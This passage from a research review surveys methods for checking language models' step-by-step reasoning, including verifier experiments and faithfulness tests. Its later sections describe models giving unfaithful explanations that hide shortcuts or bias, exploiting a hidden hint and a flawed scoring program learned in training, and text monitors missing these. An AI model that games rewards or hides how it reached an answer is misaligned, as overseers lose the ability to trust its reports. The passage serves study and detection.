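*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses the last kind of total. It reports that 49.5 percent of explanations with at least one step unsupported by the supplied text still ended in the right answer. This is different from the share of correct answers that had such a step. The researchers also chose test cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary questions.

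The table converts the other results to shares of correct answers where possible.

| Source | Models and task | What counts as a flaw | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishii and colleagues | GPT-4, 2WikiMultiHopQA from memory | Wrong or insufficient triples | 32% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ChatGPT, ComplexWebQuestions from memory | No valid path in Freebase | About 26% |
| Panda and colleagues | Seven models, arithmetic | Any wrong or missing step | 29–41% |
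| Advani | Three small models, three tasks | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models, web research | Error that affects the route to the answer | 37% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three models, physics | Any false step | 16% |
| Ren and colleagues | Frontier models, science and math | Shortcut in place of the required derivation | 8–44% |

Studies that calculate their rates from the same total may still count different kinds of flaws. Yeadon and colleagues' rate would fall from 16 to 1.3 percent if they counted only errors in the supporting argument, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' definition. The six-primes solution would pass a check for false steps, but Ren and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

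The mix of questions also matters, even when the model and the definition of a flaw are the same. Comparison questions of any kind made up about 20 percent of Ishii and colleagues' HotpotQA sample and 45 percent of their 2WikiMultiHopQA sample. A false date often leaves the answer to a comparison unchanged, so this difference alone could explain much of the gap between GPT-4's rates of 14 percent on HotpotQA and 32 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

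## Experiments with automatic step-by-step verifiers

People can check the reasoning behind a few hundred answers, but most uses of a language model produce far more. Researchers have therefore built automatic verifiers, most of which are themselves language models. These verifiers find more flawed reasoning when they judge each step separately than when they judge a whole chain at once. But they also reject sound steps, and they make more of these mistakes as chains get longer.

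### From single steps to a verdict

Most automatic verifiers work in four stages. For the Billy Giles question, they would do the following:

1. Split the reasoning. "Giles died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling" becomes three claims, about his place of death, the part of the country and the currency.
2. Find evidence for each claim. The program picks a passage from the supplied documents or searches for one. Some verifiers skip this stage and rely on what a model already knows.
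3. Judge each claim, either as a pass or fail or with a score between 0 and 1.
4. Combine the judgments into a verdict on the whole chain.

At the first stage, the designer decides how large a step should be. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows anything from a single statement to a full paragraph. Single statements show exactly where an error is, while paragraphs suit loosely written prose that is hard to split into separate claims. The designer also decides how much earlier reasoning the verifier is given. Giving it only the statements that a step depends on leaves out distracting text, but the verifier will lack a premise if the program has misidentified those statements. Giving it everything it has already accepted avoids this risk.

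Other methods check units smaller than a step. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides each step of a mathematical solution into single claims and has a language model judge each claim three times, answering only "correct" or "incorrect". *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into its premises, unstated assumptions and conclusion. A language model translates these into formal logic, and a solver then tests whether the conclusion follows. The solver's test is exact, but the language model may translate the step incorrectly.

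The last stage, combining the step scores, matters more than it may seem. If the verifier scores each step from 0 (certainly flawed) to 1 (certainly sound), the simplest methods are to take the lowest score, average the scores or multiply them.

| Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.95, one at 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Four steps at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
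| Ten steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| One step at 0.90, one at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Averaging can hide a bad step. It ranks the chain with one step at 0.30 above the chain with four steps at 0.75, although the step at 0.30 is probably flawed. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so it fits the rule that a chain is sound only if every step is. But it gives a chain of ten steps at 0.90 the same score as a single step at 0.90, even though more steps mean more chances for error.

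Multiplying the step scores takes the number of steps into account. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the errors are independent, the product is the probability that every step is sound. But errors in a chain often have a common cause. The true probability then lies between the product and the lowest score, so multiplying penalizes long chains too heavily.

Hu and colleagues accept a new step only if its own score and the average score so far are both high enough. This rule catches a single bad step as well as a run of mediocre ones.

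### Where verifiers fail on REVEAL

To measure how reliable a verifier is, researchers need reasoning in which people have already marked the bad steps. Jacovi and colleagues built the REVEAL benchmark for this purpose. It contains 1,226 chains of reasoning, with 4,207 steps in total, that three language models wrote in answer to 817 questions. Some of the questions are two-hop questions from MuSiQue, and others are about sports, general knowledge or rough numerical estimates.

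Annotators, usually five for each label, judged up to four things about a step:

- Relevance: whether the step helps to answer the question.
- Type: whether it brings in a fact, draws an inference or does both.
- Evidence, for facts: whether a Wikipedia paragraph fully supports, partly supports, contradicts or does not support the step.
- Logic, for inferences: whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

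Even human annotators found the steps difficult to label. In 18 percent of the chains, fewer than three annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. Jacovi and colleagues excluded these chains when they tested verifiers, so the results cover only the clearer cases.

The experiments scored verifiers with macro-F1, which is different from the word-overlap F1 used for answers. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label and then averages across labels, so a verifier can't score well just by always choosing the most common label.

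A fairly small classifier, trained to judge whether one text supports another, scored highest at deciding whether a paragraph fully supports a step, at 88.4. It scored only 47.3 at judging inferences, where accepting every inference would score about 44. Google's PaLM 2 did best on inferences, at 77.6, but the language models in general tended to accept inferences, including bad ones. No verifier scored above 70.7 at distinguishing a paragraph that contradicts a step from one that merely fails to support it.

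Jacovi and colleagues also compared two ways of judging a whole chain. In one, the verifier read the question, chain and evidence, then gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each step separately and rejected the chain if any step failed.

| Verifier | Single verdict | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |

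About 80 percent of the chains contained at least one flawed or unsupported step, so a rule that rejects every chain would also score about 44. Three of the four models scored below this rule when they gave a single verdict on the whole chain, but all four scored above it when they judged each step. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer ones would probably score higher. Judging step by step produced a large and consistent gain, but the scores combine chains with right and wrong answers, so they don't show how well a verifier detects correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

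Annotators compared each factual step in the benchmark with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and found no support for 38.6 percent of the steps. Jacovi and colleagues examined 20 of these unsupported steps and found that 8 were false and 12 were true. For the true steps, either the search had returned the wrong paragraph or confirming the step required background knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. A verifier that treats "no evidence found" as an error would have wrongly rejected most of this small sample.

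### Checking passages against sub-questions

The verifiers in the REVEAL tests received a paragraph chosen for each step. Many working systems instead check each retrieved passage against the original question and discard the ones that fail. Kumar (2026) shows in *Verification Without Sufficiency* why this filtering doesn't work for multi-hop questions.

The check turns the question into a statement with the answer left vague, so "Who directed *Inception*?" becomes "a person directed *Inception*". A small model then estimates the probability that a passage supports the statement. Kumar tested how well this probability separates supporting documents from distractors, using 500 questions from each multi-hop dataset and 300 from the single-hop dataset SQuAD. In a second version, the statement included the reference answer, which a real system would not have. The table gives ROC-AUC.

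| Dataset | Vague statement | Statement with the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| HotpotQA | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.523 | 0.614 |
| MuSiQue | 0.560 | 0.632 |

The check works well when one passage contains everything it needs, but no passage does for the Corliss Archer question. The article on *Kiss and Tell* identifies the actress but not her government position, while the article on Shirley Temple gives the position but may not mention that she played Corliss Archer. Neither article supports the full statement by itself, so both receive low scores.

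Putting the two supporting documents together solves this problem. On HotpotQA, ROC-AUC rose from 0.664 for single passages to 0.881 for pairs. The added length doesn't explain the improvement, because pairs of one supporting document and one distractor were longer than pairs of two supporting documents but received a lower average probability (0.13 compared with 0.54).

Kumar also tried checking each passage against a sub-question. For later hops in MuSiQue, checking against the original question identified the right passage with a ROC-AUC of only 0.546. Checking against the dataset's own sub-question, with earlier answers filled in, raised this to 0.840. The score then varied little with the number of hops: 0.848 for two-hop questions and 0.804 for four-hop questions.

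This improvement depends on good sub-questions. When a 7-billion-parameter language model wrote them from the original question alone, ROC-AUC was 0.533, no better than before. Showing the model the top search result raised ROC-AUC to 0.637. Nearly all of this gain came from two-hop questions, and it disappeared when the top result was not a supporting document. A model cannot write a precise question about the second hop without the bridge entity.

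Checking passages separately can also make answers worse. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, exact match on HotpotQA fell from 47.0 to 33.6 percent because fewer than half of the supporting documents passed the check. Kumar did not test whether checks based on sub-questions improve the final answers. Such checks may not, since the pair method ranked pairs well but chose the correct one only 44 percent of the time, and the answers were no better than with no filter.

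Search programs have a similar weakness. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) points out that ranking passages separately makes it hard to find evidence that matters only because of its connection to other evidence. A check may also fail for different reasons. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* distinguishes a search that misses the needed passage from one that finds the passage but not the needed fact, and predicts that searching again will help only when the passage is missing.

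### Using confidence to find spurious correct answers

*Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether checking small steps exposes spurious correct answers. The same researchers had earlier found false evidence behind many of GPT-4's correct answers. In this study, they measured how consistently a model gave the same evidence, without using any documents to check it.

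Each model answered every question ten times, writing evidence triples before the answer. A program picked the most common set of triples and calculated the share of runs in which each triple in that set appeared. If (Ivan Foster, born in, 1934) appeared in four of the ten runs, the model's confidence in it was 0.4. The score for the evidence was the lowest confidence among the triples. Confidence in the answer was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. For confidence in the whole chain, the model instead rated its own reasoning from 0 to 1.

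GPT-4.1 labeled correct answers as spurious or not by comparing the triples with the dataset's reference triples. A person agreed with its judgments of the evidence in 93 to 95 percent of the cases they checked. The table gives ROC-AUC for identifying spurious correct answers. The last column uses the model's own rating of each triple.

| Dataset and model | Answer | Whole chain | Triples | Triples, self-rated |
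|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEMHopQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| JEMHopQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| JEMHopQA, Phi-4 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Confidence in the answer is not much better than guessing, because a model can be unsure of a step but still give the same answer every time, as in the Billy Giles example. The triples reveal this uncertainty and gave the best results for every model.

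But the table doesn't compare the whole chain with the triples on equal terms, because the chain's score is a self-rating and the triples' score comes from ten runs. Self-ratings of triples were still better than self-ratings of the chain, which supports splitting the evidence. For Phi-4, however, self-rated triples scored only 0.62, about the same as its self-rated answers at 0.61, so most of the improvement to 0.84 came from running the model ten times.

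Ishii and colleagues also tried averaging the confidence in the triples, which worked slightly worse than taking the minimum. They did not test the product. The questions in JEMHopQA need only 2.2 triples on average, so the choice of how to combine confidences would probably matter more with longer chains.

The method has a serious weakness, because it can miss errors that a model repeats in every run. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 false triples that appeared in all ten runs. In 44 of them (49 percent), the model gave a number close to the right one, such as the year 1873 instead of 1871, or 12 cities instead of 14. In another 34, it confused similar people, companies or places.

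Near-miss numbers can leave the answer to a comparison question right, as when GPT-4 made Ivan Foster nine years too old. If every triple appears in all ten runs, the answer receives the best possible score, and the method cannot flag it without flagging every answer. Checking the answer against a document that states the correct year would reveal the error. The 90 triples were a sample of confident errors in general, so 49 percent is not the share of spurious correct answers that the method misses. The figure does show that confidence is least useful for one of the most common causes of such answers.

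True triples can also receive low confidence. In a sample of 90, the most common reason was that the model switched between several plausible values, such as different birthplaces for the pianist Don Shirley. But 10 scored low only because the model worded the same fact differently, and 8 because the question had several right answers, such as the neighbors of a city. The model may know these facts, but a verifier that relies on consistency would still flag them.

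### Checking steps while the model is reasoning

SAFE, a method by Kwon and colleagues, checks each reasoning step before the next one is written. A generator model answers the question one step at a time, and a verifier model compares each new step with the supplied passages and the earlier steps. The verifier is a version of Qwen3-8B that Kwon and colleagues trained on about 11,500 examples, many of them sound reasoning chains into which another model had inserted errors.

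Each factual step is a single triple, and the verifier sorts errors into four categories:

- Procedural errors: the step repeats earlier reasoning, goes off topic or continues after the answer has been reached.
- Attribution errors: the step is missing from the passages, contradicts them, overlooks a needed fact or skips a needed link.
- Logical errors: the step doesn't follow from the earlier ones.
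- Final-answer errors: the reasoning doesn't lead to the stated answer.

When the verifier finds an error, it returns the error type, an explanation and an instruction for correcting the error. The generator then has up to three attempts to revise the step.

Skipped links matter most for reasoning shortcuts. In one example, the question was which film's director died earlier, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*. The generator's first step was that Chester Withey died in 1939. This is true, but no step had identified him as the director of either film. After the verifier flagged the gap, the generator first established that Withey directed *Her Honor, the Governor*. When the same generator checked its own work, it accepted the original step and answered "Chester Withey" instead of naming the film.

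Kwon and colleagues tested five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Generator checks itself | 78.6 | 83.7 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| SAFE | 90.8 | 90.3 | 75.6 | 85.6 |

SAFE improved accuracy by about 9 points overall and by 12 on MuSiQue, where chains are longer. Self-checking lowered accuracy slightly, consistent with earlier evidence that self-critique can harm small models' reasoning. The harm may be larger than the main results show, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.3 percent with self-checking there, but only about 56 percent when a different model judged the answers and about 57 percent in a smaller trial. Replacing 74.3 with 56 would lower the self-checking average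 to about 71.5.

Stronger generators gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.0 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 86.7 to 90.0. Each model answered only 300 questions, so these gains amount to nine or ten more correct answers, some of which could be due to chance. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell from 82 to 80 percent. Both models are smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' models, and the effect on the strongest models could be smaller still.

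The test questions also suited the verifier because Kwon and colleagues left out those for which they had found no unbroken chain of facts in the passages. One excluded question is about the film for which Lauren Bacall's spouse won his only Oscar. The passages include Humphrey Bogart's win for *The African Queen* and his appearance with Bacall in a radio series, but not their marriage. A strict verifier would reject the true step "Bogart was Bacall's husband" as unsupported. The accuracy figures don't reflect this problem, which would arise in ordinary use.

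An improvement in accuracy doesn't measure how many spurious correct answers the verifier caught. If the verifier replaces a false step behind a correct answer with a true one, the answer is still correct and accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy does rise when the verifier helps the generator reach an answer it would otherwise have missed. The verifier often gives this kind of help, and can tell the generator what to do next even when the current step is sound, for example to look up the location of a particular lake.

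One experiment tested the effect of these instructions by removing parts of the feedback. Gemma 3 12B scored 77.8 percent without a verifier, 81.9 percent when it received only explanations of its errors, and 86.2 percent when it also received instructions. About half of the gain therefore seems to have come from the instructions.

In another trial, Kwon and colleagues removed one needed passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when it noticed that evidence was missing. Accuracy rose from 44.9 percent with the incomplete passages to 85.8 percent after the search. Before the search, three small models answered nearly half of the questions correctly without a supposedly necessary passage, so many of those answers must have rested on memory, guesses or shortcuts. Counting how many of them the verifier flagged would have tested shortcut detection directly, but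 the trial measured accuracy instead.

LogicTrack gives further evidence that sounder steps and better answers don't always go together. It also has a model rewrite steps that fail a check, but it was designed for logic problems rather than multi-hop questions about documents. On one set of logic problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54 to 80 percent while the share of steps that failed the check fell from 37 to 24 percent. On another, the share of failed steps dropped from 46 to 16 percent, but accuracy also dropped, from 62 to 55 percent.

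### How false alarms add up

Even a good verifier sometimes rejects a sound step, and the more steps a chain has, the more likely this is to happen. Suppose a chain has four steps, and the verifier rejects 80 percent of bad steps and 5 percent of sound ones. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent and that it flags a chain if it rejects any step.

A sound chain passes only if all four steps pass, so the probability of a false alarm is

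1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

A chain with one bad step escapes only if the verifier misses that step and also accepts the three sound ones. The probability that it flags the chain is therefore

1 − 0.20 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.83.

How useful these flags are depends on how common flawed chains are. The table shows the same verifier applied to 1,000 correct answers in two situations. In the first, 31 percent of the chains are flawed, as in the headline result for GPT-4. In the second, 5 percent are flawed, which may be more realistic for a model that makes few errors.

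| Out of 1,000 correct answers | 31 percent flawed | 5 percent flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains | 310 | 50 |
| Flawed chains flagged | 257 | 41 |
| Sound chains flagged | 128 | 176 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 19% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both cases, but when flawed chains are rare, four out of five flags are false alarms. The flags could still help a human reviewer, because reading 217 flagged chains to find 41 of the 50 flawed ones takes much less work than reading all 1,000. But a system that automatically rejected every flagged answer would throw away 176 sound answers to remove 41 flawed ones.

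The verifier also flags about 3 percent of flawed chains by accident, because it misses the bad step but wrongly rejects a sound one. A reviewer who looks only at the rejected step would find nothing wrong.

Finer splitting makes the problem worse unless the verifier becomes more accurate on the smaller steps. With ten steps and the same error rates, it would flag 40 percent of sound chains. To flag no more than 5 percent of sound four-step chains, it could reject at most about 1.3 percent of sound steps. A verifier's mistakes may cluster, for instance because it performs poorly on the topic of one chain and rejects several of its steps. It would then flag fewer sound chains than the calculation suggests.

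Zhang and colleagues found this trade-off in real solutions to mathematics problems. They had Qwen2.5-72B judge each solution both as a whole, using a vote among eight attempts, and one claim at a time. On a set of advanced problems, the verifier found the first error in 45 percent of flawed solutions when it checked claims separately, up from 37 percent when it judged solutions as a whole. But it also rejected 27 percent of sound solutions, up from 9 percent. On elementary word problems, both methods found the first error in about 62 percent of flawed solutions and rejected 3 to 4 percent of sound ones.

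## Experiments on whether the written steps produced the answer

Even an error-free step verifier would accept some answers that a model reached by a shortcut. Suppose a model takes the word-matching shortcut in the Schmeichel question and chooses "World's Best Goalkeeper" before it writes anything. It then writes that Kasper Schmeichel's father is Peter Schmeichel, and that the IFFHS voted Peter Schmeichel the World's Best Goalkeeper in 1992. Both steps are true, the documents support them, the second connects to the first, and the answer follows.

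Another model might identify the father first, use his name to find the award, and write the same two sentences. No verifier that reads only this text can distinguish the two models. Researchers can look for the difference by altering the question or the reasoning, or by measuring what the model would have answered before it finished writing.

### Answering sub-questions in isolation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways for a model to write out its reasoning:

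- Chain-of-thought: the model sees the whole question and writes its steps freely.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes sub-questions and answers them, all in one continuous text.
- Factored decomposition: the model writes sub-questions but answers each one in a separate prompt, without the original question or the other sub-questions. It fills in earlier answers where a later sub-question needs them. A final prompt then shows it the original question with all the sub-answers.

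One question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With factored decomposition, the model is asked when The Shins formed, in a prompt that doesn't mention the comparison. It then receives the sub-answers before answering the full question, so they can affect its answer, whereas they had no effect in the consistency tests described earlier.

The researchers tested in three ways whether the written steps produced the answer. First, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with most of the steps missing, those steps probably contributed little. Second, they had the model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite everything after it, and answer again. Third, they added a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the remark, the reasoning has left out something that influenced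 the answer.

The model was an early relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. It answered 300 questions from each of four datasets, including HotpotQA, from which the researchers kept only yes-or-no questions. The table gives percentages, except in the last row, which gives percentage points. The truncation score is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over all the places where they cut it.

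| Measure | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Average accuracy on four datasets | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by truncation | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

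Isolating the sub-questions made the answers depend more on the written steps but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. With chain-of-thought decomposition, mistakes in the steps often changed the answer, but accuracy also fell the most in response to a wrong suggestion. Both can happen because an answer can depend heavily on biased steps.

An answer can also stay the same despite a mistake in the steps, even when the model relied on them. A wrong date may not change the result of a comparison, as with GPT-4's wrong birth year for Ivan Foster, or the model may notice the mistake and correct it. The 9.6 percent for chain-of-thought therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored its steps the other 90 percent of the time.

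### What can still leak into the sub-questions

Isolation blocks the word-matching shortcut in the Schmeichel question. A model given only "Who is Kasper Schmeichel's father?" has no mention of the IFFHS or 1992 to match. Isolation also removes any wrong answer that a user suggested.

But the model has the full question in its context when it writes the sub-questions, so it can build a shortcut into them. They might cover only what the IFFHS voted a goalkeeper in 1992, which leaves out the father, or only the answer the user suggested. The final prompt includes the original question again, and the model can ignore any sub-answers that don't fit the answer it is biased toward.

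Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that bias can enter at both points, and the 9.2-point loss in accuracy suggests that some did. They also found sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and sets of sub-answers that supported more than one option. When the sub-answers supported several options, the model sometimes picked the right one without explaining why, so even accurate sub-answers didn't fully account for its choice.

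### Changing a step inside the model

When researchers edit a written step, the model may react to the inconsistency this creates in the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared such edits with a test that leaves the text unchanged. Their questions link two to six facts about invented names, so the model cannot answer from memory.

In the text test, the researchers replaced the name in one written step with another name and let the model continue. In the internal test, they kept the original name in the text but replaced the model's activations at that point (the numbers it computes as it processes the text) with activations from a run in which the step had a different result. The facts in the prompt determined which answer should follow from the changed step, and the researchers counted only switches to that exact answer.

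For Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time. Replacing the activations produced it 76.9 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent when the replacement was at a random point. Most of the written steps therefore helped determine the answer. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the activations produced the predicted answer 54.8 percent of the time, and the rate fell from 68 percent on two-hop questions to 30 percent on six-hop questions.

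Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, by 20 points on two-hop questions. Part of this gap may come from the internal test, which replaced the activations at one layer, so the model could still read the original name from earlier layers. The study also used only runs with a correct answer in the right format, and its questions offered no obvious shortcut. The steps may matter less when a model can answer from memory or by matching words.

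### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without editing any steps or planting any hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one book is longer than another and the same question with the books swapped. Each pair must have one "yes" answer and one "no". They collected ten responses to each question.

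A question pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was about 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04 percent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

Some of these failures leave an error that a step verifier could find. Gemini 1.5 Pro consistently said *House of Leaves* was about 700 pages long. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it usually said that book had more than 800 pages and answered "yes". When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it said *The Great Hunt* had about 600 pages and again answered "yes", this time correctly. Unless the two figures for *The Great Hunt* refer to different editions, at least one is false, and a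 verifier with a reliable source could catch it.

In other failures, the response that reaches the correct answer contains no error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no", because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and wrongly answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time.

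A verifier could reject the argument about continents, but it would rightly accept the argument about hemispheres, which is sound. Only the reversed question suggests that a lean toward "no" may have contributed to the first answer. Even this comparison doesn't show how the model produced any single response, because the argument about hemispheres is enough to reach "no" without any bias.

The typical model changed the facts but not the argument in 52 percent of unfaithful pairs, and the argument but not the facts in 18 percent. These shares are rough, because a language model sorted the pairs and its labels for changed arguments agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may also change because different wording leads a model to recall different facts. In that case the model would be inconsistent, but it wouldn't be inventing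 facts to justify an answer.

### Illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics

The same study examined correct answers to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. It looked for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", which are clearly invalid deductions that a model relies on without acknowledging. Unlike the reasoning shortcuts in multi-hop questions, these faults are in steps that the model wrote down.

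One problem is to find every positive whole number *n* for which the equation 2*a*^*n* + 3*b*^*n* = 4*c*^*n* has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but testing one set of values doesn't prove it.

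A step verifier should catch this, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. Arcuschin and colleagues used a form of step verification to find such cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning on, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and people reviewed the steps it flagged.

They confirmed shortcuts in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions (19 percent) without extended reasoning and in 5 of 114 (4 percent) with it. The figures were 3 of 81 for DeepSeek V3 and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering. The paper reports 8.7 percent for Qwen 72B and 2.4 percent for QwQ 32B, but it seems to have divided each model's count by the other model's number of correct answers. Its counts give 10 of 41 (24 percent) for Qwen 72B and 1 of 115 (1 percent) for QwQ.

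The human review was essential because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when judging its own solutions without extended reasoning, flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 flawed solutions but also in 40 of the other 56. A step check would have found nothing if the model had guessed *n* = 1 after the failed attempt and then written a valid proof.

### Reasoning written after the answer

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models give their answer before their reasoning. The written steps therefore could not have produced the answer, although the model may have done some of the same work internally. If those steps are sound, a verifier accepts them even though they had no effect on the answer.

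The researchers then tested how stable these explanations are with a method called MATCHA, which looks for small changes to a question that spoil the reasoning but not the answer. It works as follows:

1. Insert random tokens, equal to about a fifth of the question's length.
2. Use the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to each token, to find replacements that change the reasoning a lot and the answer little.
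3. Have a language model reject any replacement that changes the meaning of the question.

MATCHA tries to maximize *L*ᵣ − *λL*ₐ, where *L*ᵣ measures the change in the reasoning, *L*ₐ measures the change in the answer, and *λ* balances the two. A second version slightly changes the numbers that represent the question inside the model and leaves the visible text unchanged.

In one question, Joan, Sally and Jessica have 9, 5 and 2 blue balloons, and the task is to find the total. With the extra tokens inserted, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still answered 16, but in its explanation it treated some of the inserted text as a fourth person with two balloons and got a total of 18.

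The study covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. Across the models, inserting tokens made the reasoning wrong but left the answer right in 4 to 14 percent of the cases originally answered correctly. Changing the internal numbers did so in 6 to 15 percent. More often, the answer became wrong too. With inserted tokens, Llama-3-8B got both wrong in about 30 percent of cases and only the reasoning wrong in 14 percent.

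Much of the effect occurs even when the tokens are random. On multi-step word problems, random tokens spoiled Llama-3-8B's reasoning without changing its answer in 10.0 percent of cases, compared with 14.7 percent for tokens chosen by MATCHA. The result shows that an explanation written after an answer can become wrong while the answer stays the same. It doesn't show how often this happens when a model reasons first, because a mistake in the reasoning can then carry over into the answer. A step verifier could catch errors like the fourth person, but the sound explanations the models gave for the unaltered questions are a harder problem.

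### Measuring when a model commits to its answer

If a model reasons before it answers, researchers can interrupt it and measure how strongly it already favors one answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, used this idea to build ConfLens, a detector for reasoning that hides a shortcut. They created shortcuts in three ways, so that they would know which responses depended on one:

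- Stated hint: the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is the correct one.
- Hidden hint: the question's index number is the correct answer. The researchers trained the model on such questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a scoring program accepts, until it learned to use the number.
- Flawed scoring: during training, the scoring program also accepts any number divisible by 5, so the model can earn rewards without solving the problem.

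A response counts as a shortcut if its answer passes with the hint or scoring flaw in place but fails without it. For the hints, the researchers reran the model on the question without the hint. For flawed scoring, they checked the same answer with the original scoring program.

ConfLens then examines the response in three stages:

1. Split the reasoning into steps. After each step, insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
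2. Record the probability *p*ᵢ that the model gives to each possible next token, and calculate the confidence *C* = Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.
3. Plot *C* over the course of the reasoning and calculate the area under the curve. A large area means that the model was confident early, and ConfLens flags the response if the area is above a threshold.

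If the model is evenly split between two tokens, *C* is −0.69. If it gives one of them 99 percent probability, *C* rises to −0.06. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it covers only the first token, so it can miss uncertainty between two answers that begin with the same token.

The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall in flagging shortcuts, for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems. The text monitor is GPT-4o, which read each response and gave a single verdict. TRACE is an earlier method that samples eight answers at each interruption.

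| Method | Stated hint | Hidden hint | Flawed scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| TRACE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ConfLens | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The monitor did poorly throughout. If half of the responses were shortcuts, a rule that flagged everything would score 0.67. ConfLens did much better on the two kinds of shortcut that the model had learned in training. Its scores there were no better than TRACE's, and its main advantage was speed, at 0.35 seconds per question instead of 3.82. It was also somewhat better on the stated hint. On programming questions it scored 0.63, 0.75 and 0.80, compared with the monitor's 0.63, 0.38 and 0.52.

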